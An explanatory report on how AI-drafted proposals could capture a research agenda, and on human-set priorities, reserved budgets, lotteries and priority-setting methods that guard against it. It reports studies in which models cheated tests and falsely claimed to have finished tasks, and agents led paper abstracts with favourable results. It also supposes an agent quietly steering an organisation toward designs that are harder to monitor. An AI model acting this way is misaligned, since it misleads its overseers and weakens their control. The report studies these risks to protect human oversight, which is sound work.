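# Human-set research priorities, reserved budgets and lotteries as guards against AI control of the research agenda

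## How AI systems can come to set a research agenda

Human-set priorities, reserved budgets and lotteries are three ways of dividing research money and computing power so that people, rather than AI systems, keep deciding which questions receive them. The need for such rules is recent. Software used to carry out analyses that a researcher had chosen, but AI systems now also suggest hypotheses, plan experiments and propose next steps. A laboratory that accepts enough of these suggestions may change direction without anyone there deciding that it should.

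A research agenda is the set of questions on which an organisation actually spends money, compute (processing time on computer chips) and attention. Spending records are a better guide to it than a strategy document, which may describe something quite different. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a news report on figures that the AI developer Anthropic published in September 2026, gives a very coarse picture of the company's agenda in a sample week in July. About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. Within the part of that research that AI systems drove, the share was about 12%.

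Agenda capture occurs when some party's influence, intended or not, decides what an organisation studies, in place of the people with the authority to decide. Two of the routes to capture described below can occur without anyone intending it.

### Power over the candidate pool

Choosing research projects usually takes two steps. A drafter, which may be a person or an AI system, writes a set of questions or proposals, called the candidate pool. Then someone with formal authority, such as a committee or a director, picks from it. Because they can fund only what is in the pool, the drafter also has power over what gets funded. Political scientists have modelled this form of power in detail.

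An invented funder will serve as the running example. It has 100 project slots a year, each worth the same amount of funding or compute, and a committee of people fills all of them. Suppose that 500 questions deserve a slot and the drafter submits 150. The committee funds 100 and turns down 50. People have then approved every funded project, but the drafter has made 350 of the 400 rejections by leaving out questions that the committee never saw.

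The drafter has less power if committee members can add their own questions or ask for a larger pool. Whether they do so depends on whether they have time and notice that something is missing.

### Three routes to capture

A misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could favour questions that suit its own goals and leave out others.

Capture can also happen without any such goals, through errors that many AI systems share. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines this possibility for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. It deliberately sets sabotage aside, and its argument is meant to hold even for agents that pursue no hidden objective.

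The argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria of success on which experts agree, while fuzzy tasks don't. Some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, are easy to supervise because anyone can check the answer. Others are hard to supervise because people misjudge them in systematic ways. Bowkis and colleagues include steering a body of research among these hard tasks, since it requires judging whether a direction is worth pursuing and whether the body of work is broad enough. If they are right, a committee's approval of a set of AI-drafted questions is weak evidence that the set is good.

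Alignment research is especially exposed because its most direct test is unsafe. A team trying to make a model more capable can train it, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. To test alignment in the same way, researchers would have to put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and see what it did. They therefore study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system. Human scientists can also misjudge indirect evidence. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an aether, and the idea was dropped only after experiments and then relativity. That delay did little harm in physics, but in alignment the correction might arrive only after a developer has released a dangerous system.

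AI drafters make the problem worse in two ways. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents that share weights (the learned numbers inside a model), training data and training methods also tend to make the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all seem to show a new model is safe but rest on one unexamined assumption about how such models behave. Counting them as ten independent results produces false confidence. The same reasoning applies to a pool of candidate questions, although the paper does not develop that case. Ten agents may submit ten differently worded questions that all assume the same view of the problem. Reviewers can find mistakes in the proposals they receive, but they cannot review a question that no agent thought to ask.

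The paper also describes a possible later stage of automation in which agents propose research directions and even invent the metrics that others use to judge success, while people evaluate the outputs and allocate resources, much as a funding body does. A flaw in an agent-made metric would then spread to all the work that optimises against it. This is an argument about what could happen. The measurements the paper cites show that systems can present failed work as success, but not which research questions they would propose. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

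In the essay *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), Jeannot, a researcher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, raises a similar worry about science at large. When agents built on the same underlying models generate the hypotheses, design the experiments and validate the results, there is no independent check on a bias introduced at the start. If developers then train new models on the published results, the bias also shapes the next round of hypotheses. But Jeannot also says that AI systems are free of the confirmation biases that lead whole research communities to miss promising directions. The two claims are in some tension, and Jeannot measures neither effect. AI drafters could plausibly correct some human blind spots while adding others of their own. The net effect is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs by field.

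Gradual drift requires no error either. AI systems produce proposals cheaply and in quantity, and quantity alone can move an agenda. Suppose that people send the invented funder 200 proposals every year, that AI systems send A proposals, and that the committee is equally likely to pick any of them. The expected number of slots for people's proposals is

100 × 200 / (200 + A).

With no AI proposals, people's ideas fill all 100 slots. They fill about 50 when there are 200 AI proposals and about 10 when there are 1,800, even though people write as many proposals as before and the committee shows no preference. A moderate preference for human ideas would only partly offset this decline. If the committee were three times as likely to pick a given human proposal as a given AI one, people's ideas would still fill only about 25 slots in the year with 1,800 AI proposals.

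Real committees do not pick at random, and careful reading would weed out the AI proposals if they were mostly poor, but careful reading becomes harder as the number of proposals grows. At an hour per proposal, the committee's reading grows from 200 hours to 2,000, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Anthropic published a study of its own workforce in October 2026. According to a Russian-language news report, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), reading everything that interactive sessions with Claude (Anthropic's AI model) produced could take more than half the working week in some teams. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. These figures cover everyday work rather than the choice of research questions,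 but they suggest that human attention is the scarce resource.

The natural response is to let software do the first reading, which moves selection one step further from people. Safety monitoring at Anthropic already works this way. Mint reports that an automated system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or one in 2,000, reach a person. This may be a sensible way to look for dangerous behaviour, since most records are harmless. But if a funder filtered research proposals this way, its committee would be choosing from a pool that software had written and sorted.

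### What the laboratories report about who sets direction

AI developers say that people still direct their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states, "People still set our research priorities," and adds that people also judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It also announces that OpenAI has built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

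OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI. The first phase, "Decide", covers what to work on and where to allocate resources. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text and code that agents produced. This is some evidence that people kept the planning, but it is weaker than it looks, because an agent that drafts plans could steer a great deal of work while producing little text. A list of twenty proposed experiments takes up a page, while running them may generate millions of words of code and logs. OpenAI also calls its measurement efforts preliminary.

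One episode in the document shows how easily a research agenda can change while the stated priorities stay the same. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week the share of chips going to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2%, but work on other models grew enough to offset about 85% of the decline. As far as the document indicates, people decided how to reuse the compute. Still, compute that suddenly becomes free tends to go to whatever is ready to run, and AI drafters can always have something ready.

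Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The figure measures who carries out tasks, though Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the work as "driven by" Claude, which could suggest that Claude also picks the direction. Mint explains that the figure rests on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. "Leads" means AL4, where a person writes a high-level prompt and supervises, and the AI can do most of the work in between. Identifying the problem and working out what needs doing are part of the description of AL5, and Anthropic says none of the work it measured has reached that level. The figure doesn't track where the idea behind a prompt came from, so work would still count as AL4 if the person supervising it had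 typed in a question that Claude suggested the day before. Anthropic compiled the figure itself from its own Slack messages and other internal records.

An outside check followed in November from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remain in control and that much of the acceleration comes from their use of AI as a research assistant, though with "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish broadly agreed in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), noting METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training alone.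 METR's assessment is better evidence than a company's word, but outsiders cannot fully examine it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

These sources suggest that people at both companies probably still choose the main directions. The published figures don't include how many of the questions under study began as AI suggestions, which an observer would need to know to detect drift. Researchers have begun to run experiments on whether people choose directions better than AI systems do.

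### Human-set does not mean broadly set

A research agenda can be narrow even when humans set all of it. Jeannot makes this point about the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that links supercomputers, AI systems and 17 national laboratories, with Nvidia and OpenAI among its partners. He argues that science has benefited from having its agenda spread across thousands of researchers who follow their own curiosity, and that nobody planned the discovery of penicillin, whereas infrastructure of this size reflects the decisions of a few political and industrial actors. The programme covers energy, materials, biology and defence-related physics but leaves out climate science. Jeannot calls the omission deliberate, inferring intent from the administration's wider record on climate research. He is more concerned that once most science runs on such infrastructure, questions outside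 its scope will take longer to study and become harder to fund, even if nobody forbids them.

Jeannot also calls this capture, which stretches the word beyond the definition given above. A government has the authority to set priorities for its own laboratories, even if it sets them unwisely. The distinction matters because the measures that follow can help the people in charge keep control of an agenda, but do not settle who those people should be. A funder whose committee consists of three executives could adopt every measure and keep AI systems from setting its direction, but its agenda would still reflect those executives' interests.

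### Three measures

A priority list is a written list of areas or questions that people have decided should receive resources. The invented funder might divide its 100 slots among ten areas before anyone reads a proposal. AI drafters could then flood an area with candidates without increasing its share, and an area with no good candidates would have empty slots that somebody had to explain. Lists become outdated, and the same few authors may keep writing their own interests into them. Rotation is meant to counter both problems by replacing some or all of the list or its authors on a fixed schedule.

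A reserved budget is a share of money or compute that only eligible proposals can win, in this case proposals from people. If the funder reserves 30 slots, people's ideas can fill all 30 however many AI proposals arrive. Without the reserve, people's ideas would be expected to win 10 slots in the year with 1,800 AI proposals. The funder needs a way to test whether a question is human-proposed, meaning that its central idea came from a person, even if software helped search the literature or write the proposal. Checking where an idea came from is much harder than checking whose name is on the form.

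In a partial lottery, reviewers screen or rank proposals and chance decides among some of those that remain. Some public research funders already use one. The simplest version gives every proposal that meets a minimum standard of quality the same chance. An AI system that has learned to write what reviewers like gains nothing from extra polish once its proposal meets that standard. But the draw does not change the make-up of the pool. If all 2,000 proposals in the example qualified, a fair lottery would give people's ideas about 10 slots, as the indifferent committee did.

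No one appears to have published a trial of any of these measures in AI-run research. The evidence for them comes mostly from research funding and politics, where people wrote the proposals and each took some effort to write.

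## Deciding which choices people keep

To protect human control over its research agenda, an organisation must first decide which choices people will make. A rule that people "set the direction" could mean that they name a field once a year or that they approve every experiment. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) define direction-setting as deciding which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run. They treat authorization, the approval of consequential steps such as a costly training run or the release of a model, as a separate function. They agree with the companies that people still set the higher-level directions, but they also cite an Anthropic project in which AI agents designed every experiment and direction-setting was the only meaningful human role. Under Apollo's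 definition, those agents did part of the direction-setting too. The term covers choices of very different sizes, and an organisation has to separate them before it can assign them.

### Four decisions

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates three decisions: which area to work in, which specific question to write and pursue within that area, and which results to publish. This report adds a fourth, which is how to measure success. If the invented funder gives some of its slots to crop disease, it has chosen an area. Whether planting two wheat varieties together slows the spread of rust is a question within that area. Success could mean fewer infected leaves, a larger harvest or a higher income for the farmer, and one experiment might succeed by the first measure and fail by the third. Someone also has to decide whether to publish the trials with disappointing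 results.

Automated research systems have divided these decisions between people and AI in different ways. As Fujimura points out, The AI Scientist, which writes machine-learning papers, worked within a subfield its user specified, and the developers of its successor picked the most promising complete output to submit to a workshop. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide to AI-assisted mathematics and machine learning, leaves more to people even at the highest level of autonomy it describes. The researcher starts with a question or an idea and writes a plan covering goals, metrics, constraints and promising directions. The agent runs one experiment after another without waiting, while the researcher checks in occasionally and adjusts the priorities. The guide warns that an agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long, especially if the plan lacks detail.

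### Setting only the area

Fujimura's study, dated 29 October 2026, is the closest look so far at what happens when people choose the research area but leave the choice of question to an AI. Fujimura's system is an off-the-shelf coding agent with a long instruction document. In each run, the agent writes candidate questions, chooses one, carries out the study on a laptop and writes a paper. Fujimura developed the system over 13 runs, revising the document between them, and recorded each version's instructions about the area, the topics of the candidate questions and the study the agent chose.

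The instructions for the first run named no area. The agent listed two candidates, picked a classical probability problem and finished in about 12 minutes of its three hours. For the next nine runs the instructions set the field to computer science, and small changes in wording coincided with large changes in the candidates. Under one version, which gave candidates points for addressing "problems of the AI era", 9 of 16 candidates from Claude Opus 5.5 and 8 of 11 from GPT-6 concerned AI or tools for AI agents. A later version named future autonomous research agents as the readers, and in two runs 16 of 19 and 15 of 18 of Opus's candidates were about the behaviour of language models or about research practice. Fujimura then changed the intended readers to researchers and practitioners in the field. The next run, by a different model, gpt-6.1-sol, contained no candidates on AI or research practice,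 although that model had written four in its previous run.

The largest shift came when Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence suggesting research on societal problems with open data. None of the 30 candidates in the two runs before this change concerned societal problems, compared with 14 of 15 in the run after it. The agent's chosen study changed from caching computer workflows to monitoring drinking water for PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals.

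Fujimura calls these results "observations, not controlled comparisons". The model, its working environment and other parts of the instructions also changed during development, and Fujimura classified the candidates. The version that switched to societal problems also dropped the field, added the hint, named new readers and barred the agent from deriving topics from the run's resource limits. But the model and its environment stayed the same across that change, and a jump from 0 of 30 to 14 of 15 is unlikely to be due to chance. The instructions very probably caused most of the jump, though the effects of the individual edits can't be separated.

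The candidates also reflected influences that nobody intended. In run 010, 7 of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or the removal of duplicate data. The instructions had placed similar limits on the run itself, and the agent appeared to be taking its topics from its own working conditions. The choice of model may also matter. In one late run, 14 of Opus's 15 candidates used Japanese institutions and data, while the gpt-6.1-sol runs used none, although both models had received their instructions in Japanese. The evidence is slim, but it suggests that a funder that switched AI suppliers might get questions about a different country, even if its stated research areas stayed the same.

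Setting the area also did little to guarantee variety within it. Runs 009 and 010 had the same area setting, and Fujimura matched seven pairs of candidates between them, although neither run had access to the other's output. The 30 candidates from the two runs therefore contained only about 23 different ideas. A funder that asks the same model for a second batch of questions will probably get many of the first batch again.

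For the evaluation, Fujimura froze the system and reported five consecutive runs. The first was a pilot, and the other four followed a plan registered in advance. That plan had excluded the pilot and called for five later runs, but Fujimura added the pilot after seeing three results and cancelled the last run. Fujimura reports this as a deviation. Each of the five runs produced a finished paper without research advice from a person. The agents wrote 77 candidates across nine fields, from health to cultural heritage, and all concerned society or the environment, as the instructions had suggested. But four of the five chosen studies relied on satellite embeddings (numerical summaries of satellite images), and two used the same inventory of American wetlands. Fujimura traces part of this narrowing to the procedure, which required a recent technology, public data and a public source of correct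 answers. A person who had set the area as "societal problems" might be surprised to receive mostly studies of land cover.

Criticism from a second AI model changed how the agents measured and compared things in every run, but never affected which question they picked. AI reviewers from two other model families gave the papers average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10, with low marks for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. These AI opinions are uncalibrated, and Fujimura plans a separate evaluation by people.

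Handing over the decision about which outputs to report also proved harder than a simple rule suggests. Fujimura reported every run, so nobody could hide a failed study, but the agents still chose what to emphasize within each paper. One draft's abstract led with the largest of four estimates. Another presented a gain without mentioning that control tests with scrambled data had produced changes just as large. An AI reviewer with access to the records caught both problems, and the agents corrected them.

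If a few sentences can redirect a research programme, whoever edits them holds much of the power over its agenda. During development, an AI management agent filled in the instructions for each run and then wrote an assessment, which led to the next version. Fujimura approved the instructions, but AI advice informed even the decision that the study reserves for a person. An organisation where people choose only the research area should treat its prompts as policy documents and record who proposed each change.

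### Starting from a human idea

Besides choosing the research area, people could supply the idea that agents start from. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared agents that started from a human idea with agents that did not. The task was to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate evaluator. The evaluator scored the model on several benchmarks (fixed tests with automatic scoring) and disqualified it if its general abilities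 had clearly dropped. The agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had each worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the failures. They started 30 runs from one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups used the same models and worked on the same seven failures, and they scored similarly. Another test, on jailbreaks, compared three types of five-agent team, with seven runs of each. Some teams received no human idea, some shared one and some received five different ones. The teams with no human idea scored highest, though the differences were within the margin of error.

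Five different starting points might at least have kept the search broad. To measure breadth, Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and calculated the Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of recent methods that belong to family i. H is 0 bits when every method comes from one family and 3 bits when all eight families are equally common. Teams with five human ideas began at 1.9 bits, which is about as varied as 3.7 equally common families (2 to the power 1.9). Teams with one shared idea began at 1.5 bits, or about 2.8 families. The difference vanished within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, or about 1.3 families.

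The experiment was a weak test of whether human direction adds anything. The instructions told the agents to implement the human idea faithfully, then improve it, and to drop it if another approach clearly won. All the agents had also read the same survey of earlier research. Chen and colleagues therefore say that the comparison tests only whether it matters who picks the initial direction, not whether human ideas help. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared a core mechanism, which was to train the model to keep to its own honest answer when a user pressured it. If people and agents would have started with similar ideas anyway, it should make little difference which of them picks the initial direction.

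People had also made the larger choices of failures, models, benchmarks and rules before any agent began. The benchmarks, which measured success, appear to have done more than the starting idea to determine whether the agents produced anything useful. In a separate test, one team optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. On two related benchmarks that the team had not used, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. In a larger trial on jailbreaks, each of three teams raised its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the tests it had not seen was close to zero.

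Having people supply the starting points did not visibly lower scores, which should encourage anyone who favors that approach, but it did cost money. A single human idea could cost more than all the agent work that followed it. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea, or as much as $1,200. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost $960 over 48 hours, not counting the cost of the chips used for training.

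The agents were free to abandon the human idea, and requiring them to keep it throughout could have lowered their scores where the idea was weak. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, although the people who wrote the ideas could not revise them after seeing results.

Neither conclusion extends to questions without a benchmark. Both groups of runs worked on the same problems, so one score could rank all their answers. No such score exists for comparing a study of crop disease with a study of teacher training, and a funder that adopted one would already have made much of the decision. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models to justify one. Before agents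 can work on such a failure in this way, somebody has to notice it and decide that it matters. People may be bad at that too, as Bowkis and colleagues would expect of a fuzzy task, so the lack of evidence does not favour human judgment either.

Some evidence suggests that agents find open-ended choices harder than raising a score. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), which describes an automated research loop for four-legged robots, argues that no one can derive a research direction from the metric the loop is optimising. It says that without outside direction, such loops tend to settle on small refinements of the current best design. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study of three agents working on the retrieval of telecom support tickets, found that the agents favoured local improvements over changes to the overall architecture. The study covered only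 one task, for which people had supplied the data, evaluation and baselines, and newer agents may do better. The alignment agents also converged, with 98% of their methods on sycophancy following one published approach. Their scores still rose, so convergence may do no harm on a well-measured task. Across an organisation's whole agenda, however, it would leave other questions unstudied, and the scores would not show the loss.

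### The argument from authority and understanding

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, assume that AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. They want a reason for people to keep deciding that would still hold once agents improved, unlike evidence that agents choose badly. In their view, science exists partly so that people can understand the world and decide together what to do in it. From this they derive a two-part test for delegating a research task. The first part, human understanding, requires that the scientific community can still explain, defend and contest the results and keeps the skills to do so. The second, human direction, requires that accountable people judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. Stakeholders, including the communities that research affects, keep authority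 over goals and priorities, while researchers keep authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretation.

One objection to leaving these choices with people is that a perfect AI could work out what the public wanted and might then choose questions more fairly than today's funders do. Heidari and Mohseni accept that such a system might choose well, and they would welcome its proposals. But they think that people form their values partly by deliberating about them, and that a decision gets its authority from that process. They compare this to an election, where someone who could predict the result with certainty would still have no right to cancel the vote and announce the winner.

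The comparison works best for public money. Citizens have a claim to take part in deciding what a national science agency studies. Few do at present, which Heidari and Mohseni treat as a reason to include more people. A private laboratory where three executives choose the research has no election for an AI system to replace. Another part of their argument matters more there. Until someone can independently confirm that an AI system is reliable and pursues the right aims, people need a check on it that does not depend on the system.

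Direction, as Heidari and Mohseni use the word, still allows AI systems to draft questions and people to delegate many routine choices. They ask that a named researcher answer for each question, give reasons for pursuing it and have real authority to reject what the AI proposes. These conditions are easier to check than whether the researcher really chose a question that an AI system had ranked first, which no outsider can see.

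In the philosophy preprint *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi raises four concerns about systems that predict discoveries or recommend research ideas. The first is performativity, where a prediction changes the thing it predicts. Suppose software forecasts which 100 questions the invented funder will choose, and the busy committee sees the forecast and funds 90 of them. The forecast looks 90% accurate, but that could be because the software recognises good questions or only because the committee follows the software. To tell which, the funder would have to know what the committee would have chosen without the forecast.

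His second concern is that a model trained on published papers learns which topics attract money, well-connected researchers and citations, so it may predict that a topic will be studied even if it isn't worth studying. His third is that these systems may recombine familiar ideas well but miss new ways of looking at a problem, so that many researchers who rely on a few of them drift towards the same topics. Chen and colleagues found some evidence that instructions can help with this. When they accepted only methods that an AI judge found sufficiently novel, the winning sycophancy method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, while the human ideas scored 36. The more novel sycophancy method did worse in a behavioural audit, but the more novel method for power seeking did much better.

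Khosrowi's fourth concern, about values, covers four problems with the simplest division of labour, in which people set the values and goals and the system steers the research within them. Researchers often discover what they care about during the work, as happened when machine-learning research raised questions of fairness and bias. The system's recommendations may contain values that its users can't see. Researchers in a hurry to publish have reasons to skip reflecting on their values. And most existing systems give users no way to state their values. Fujimura's runs suggest that this last problem is fading, since a general-purpose agent responded strongly to a sentence about its area. The other three remain, and they count against any scheme in which people set an area once and then leave.

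These are mostly arguments about what could go wrong. Khosrowi says adoption of such systems is still largely speculative and calls for experiments on how they affect the choice of research.

### What keeping a choice costs

The main argument against human choice is delay. Pistillo and colleagues use Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far one slow step limits a whole process. If people's decisions took up a share h of the original research time, and agents now do everything else s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

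1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If human decisions made up 10% of the original research time and agents do the rest of the work 100 times faster, research speeds up about 9 times. If they made up 5%, it speeds up about 17 times, and at 1%, about 50 times. Each cut in the human share therefore brings a larger gain than the one before, so the pressure to remove people grows as fewer of their tasks remain. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition between companies to strengthen this pressure.

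The formula assumes that agents stop and wait while people decide, so when a decision is made matters as much as how long it takes. A committee that revises its list of research areas once a year delays nobody, because work continues under the old list while it meets. But if a person must approve each experiment, agents have to wait in every cycle. An organisation can reduce the delay substantially by having people make the large, infrequent decisions and leaving the small, frequent ones to agents.

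Delay can also lead to deaths if AI-led research would have found a treatment sooner. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment that works before anyone understands it, as they did for more than a century with general anaesthesia. In an emergency, they would let research proceed without that understanding, provided that the stakes are exceptional, stakeholders or their representatives agree democratically, researchers disclose the decision and the results later get priority for study. They would keep human direction even then. One argument for this is that choosing a question usually takes far less time than understanding the answer. They admit that their replies do not fully remove the harm from delay.

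People may also choose badly. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that human judgment can be biased, slow or captured by narrow interests, and they ask people to set standards in advance for judging AI proposals and to overrule them openly. Openness helps only if someone outside the committee reads its reasons and can act on them. A committee of crop scientists can always find a respectable reason to fund more crop science, and it has more chances to do so when people control each question than when they control only broad areas.

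Finally, agents may acquire good research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. Pistillo and colleagues cite reports that agents are already getting better at proposing experiments. But *Atria Dawn* (2026) argues that a gap remains, because a finished experiment does not by itself show whether to refine an approach, question an assumption or try something else. If that gap closes, the case for having people pick individual experiments will weaken, and agents that could recognise a better goal halfway through a project would be worth listening to.

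An agent can have good taste without being loyal, however. An agent with excellent judgment and the wrong aims could steer a company towards AI designs that are harder to monitor, a danger that Pistillo and colleagues describe. They also expect reviewers to find misalignment harder to spot in high-level decisions than in narrow tasks. Better taste would make such an agent more persuasive. Employers still ask talented human researchers what they are working on, even though they have known human researchers for much longer than AI agents.

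These choices might take less of people's time if software could stand in for their judgment. The robot-navigation system in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* sends each decision about research direction to a program that encodes one researcher's taste. This saves the researcher's time, but the agents then follow a record of what that person thought earlier, and someone has to notice when it is out of date.

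The invented funder could sensibly start by having people choose the areas and success measures for all 100 slots, but come up with the questions for only some of them. Choosing the areas takes little effort and has a large effect, and a poor success measure can waste all the work done under it. The table compares the options using made-up but plausible workloads. It assumes a committee of ten people, ten areas, 500 candidate questions that take an hour each to read, and 100 final reports that take three hours each. It also assumes 150 experiments per project, each taking ten minutes to approve. The figure of 150 is roughly the number of methods behind each of the best results in the alignment study.

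| What people decide | Control it gives | Human time per year | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The areas | The subjects that receive slots | 160 hours (two days for each member) | Which questions agents pick within an area, and how much they repeat themselves |
| The success measures | What agents work towards, and when a project counts as a success | 160 hours (two people for one day per area) | Aims that nobody can measure, and results that look good only on the chosen measure |
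| The questions, chosen from AI drafts | Which of the drafted questions go ahead | 500 hours | Questions that no agent drafted |
| The questions, written by people | Where each project starts | 800 hours (eight hours for each of 100 questions) | Where agents take the project afterwards, and the biases of the people who write |
| Every experiment | Each step of the work | 2,500 hours | Whether tired reviewers still read what they approve |
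| Which outputs to report | What other researchers, and later AI systems, learn from the work | 300 hours | The choice of questions, which agents have already made, and the temptation to hide failures |

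## Writing and rotating a list of priorities

People who want to choose research areas themselves still have to agree on a list. The person or software that reduces thousands of concerns to a few lines has a good deal of influence. The James Lind Alliance (2021), a British non-profit initiative that helps patients, carers and clinicians choose questions for medical research, has published a detailed guidebook to its method. Each exercise covers one condition or area of care, typically takes 12 to 18 months and ends in a "Top 10" list of questions for research funders.

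### From survey to top ten

A steering group of about 12 patients, carers and clinicians first agrees on the scope and publishes a protocol. A neutral adviser chairs its meetings. Drug companies can't vote on the priorities, and neither can researchers who don't treat patients, because both already have other ways to influence what gets studied. An AI drafter would have no vote for the same reason.

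The group then runs an open survey, usually for two or three months. The survey invites people to write about what matters to them, since few people outside research think in terms of research questions. An exercise on contraception drew 480 questions from 318 people, and one on bipolar disorder drew 14,398 from 3,285. Surveys miss some groups, so organisers may have to seek them out. In a Dutch exercise on juvenile arthritis, children aged 10 to 13 supplied about 90 questions through focus groups. At the final workshop, one question returned to the top ten partly because children had ranked it highest.

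An information specialist removes submissions that fall outside the scope and combines similar ones into summary questions. The specialist also checks whether research has already answered these questions, using clinical guidelines and systematic reviews (structured summaries of all the studies on a question) less than three years old. The remaining questions, ideally no more than about 70, go out in a second survey. Respondents choose ten, and in some exercises also rank them. The organisers make one ranking from the choices of patients and carers and another from those of clinicians, then add the two so that the larger group can't outvote the smaller.

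About 25 questions reach a one-day workshop of 12 to 30 people. Three small groups each rank every question. The facilitators combine the rankings, mix the participants into new groups and ask them to revise the combined list. All the participants then settle the top ten together by discussion, or by a vote if discussion fails. According to the guidebook, different people on a different day might produce a different list. The interview study *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership* (Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues, 2020) likewise concluded that uncertainties about the process may influence which priorities emerge.

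In the exercise on type 2 diabetes, more than 2,500 people submitted over 8,000 questions, which the organisers reduced to 114 before anyone ranked them. In the second survey, patients and clinicians ranked the questions so differently that the steering group decided not to combine their rankings. Instead it drew a shortlist of 23 questions from the top tens of people with diabetes, their carers and groups of healthcare professionals, and added one that Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents had ranked highly.

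### Where an AI system could shape the list

The guidebook predates the wide use of chatbots, so the effects of AI on each step are inferences. The James Lind Alliance already requires several of the records in the last column.

| Step | How an AI system could change the result | What would help people notice |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | Respondents who ask the same chatbot for ideas send in the same concerns, and automated accounts send many more | A limit on submissions per person, and a record of who sent each one |
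| Removing what is out of scope | A classifier discards unusual concerns that fit no category | A separate list of removals for the steering group to review |
| Merging and rewording | A model decides which concerns count as the same and whose wording survives | Every original submission, stored beside the question that replaced it |
| Evidence check | A model wrongly reports that research has answered a question | A citation for each decision, which a person opens and reads |
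| Second survey | Plain-language explanations make some questions sound more urgent, or automated accounts vote | A named author for each explanation, and checks on who responded |
| Workshop | Background notes on the question cards favour some options | A steering group that reads the notes against the original submissions |
| Turning priorities into studies | A drafter narrows a broad priority to the version it finds easiest | A comparison of each study with the concerns behind it |

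Merging offers the most room for influence. The guidebook calls it "interpretative and subjective", and its examples support this. In an exercise on mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos can cause, three comments described a family doctor who visited or phoned regularly, a hospice nurse always available by phone and a set of numbers to call with questions. The summary question was whether weekly telephone support during chemotherapy would reduce hospital admissions, side effects and anxiety. None of the three comments mentions chemotherapy, a weekly schedule or hospital admissions, although the guidebook prints only a sample of the submissions. In another case, a carer asked whether pilates or yoga could build lung capacity and ease pain, and a clinician asked about exercise to prevent loss of fitness. The resulting question was about the best treatment for breathlessness and did not mention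 pain.

People made those choices, and some rewording is unavoidable because researchers can't test a general remark about helpful nurses in a trial. A human specialist's habits also affect a whole list, but a single AI model could do the merging for lists in many organisations and affect them all in the same way.

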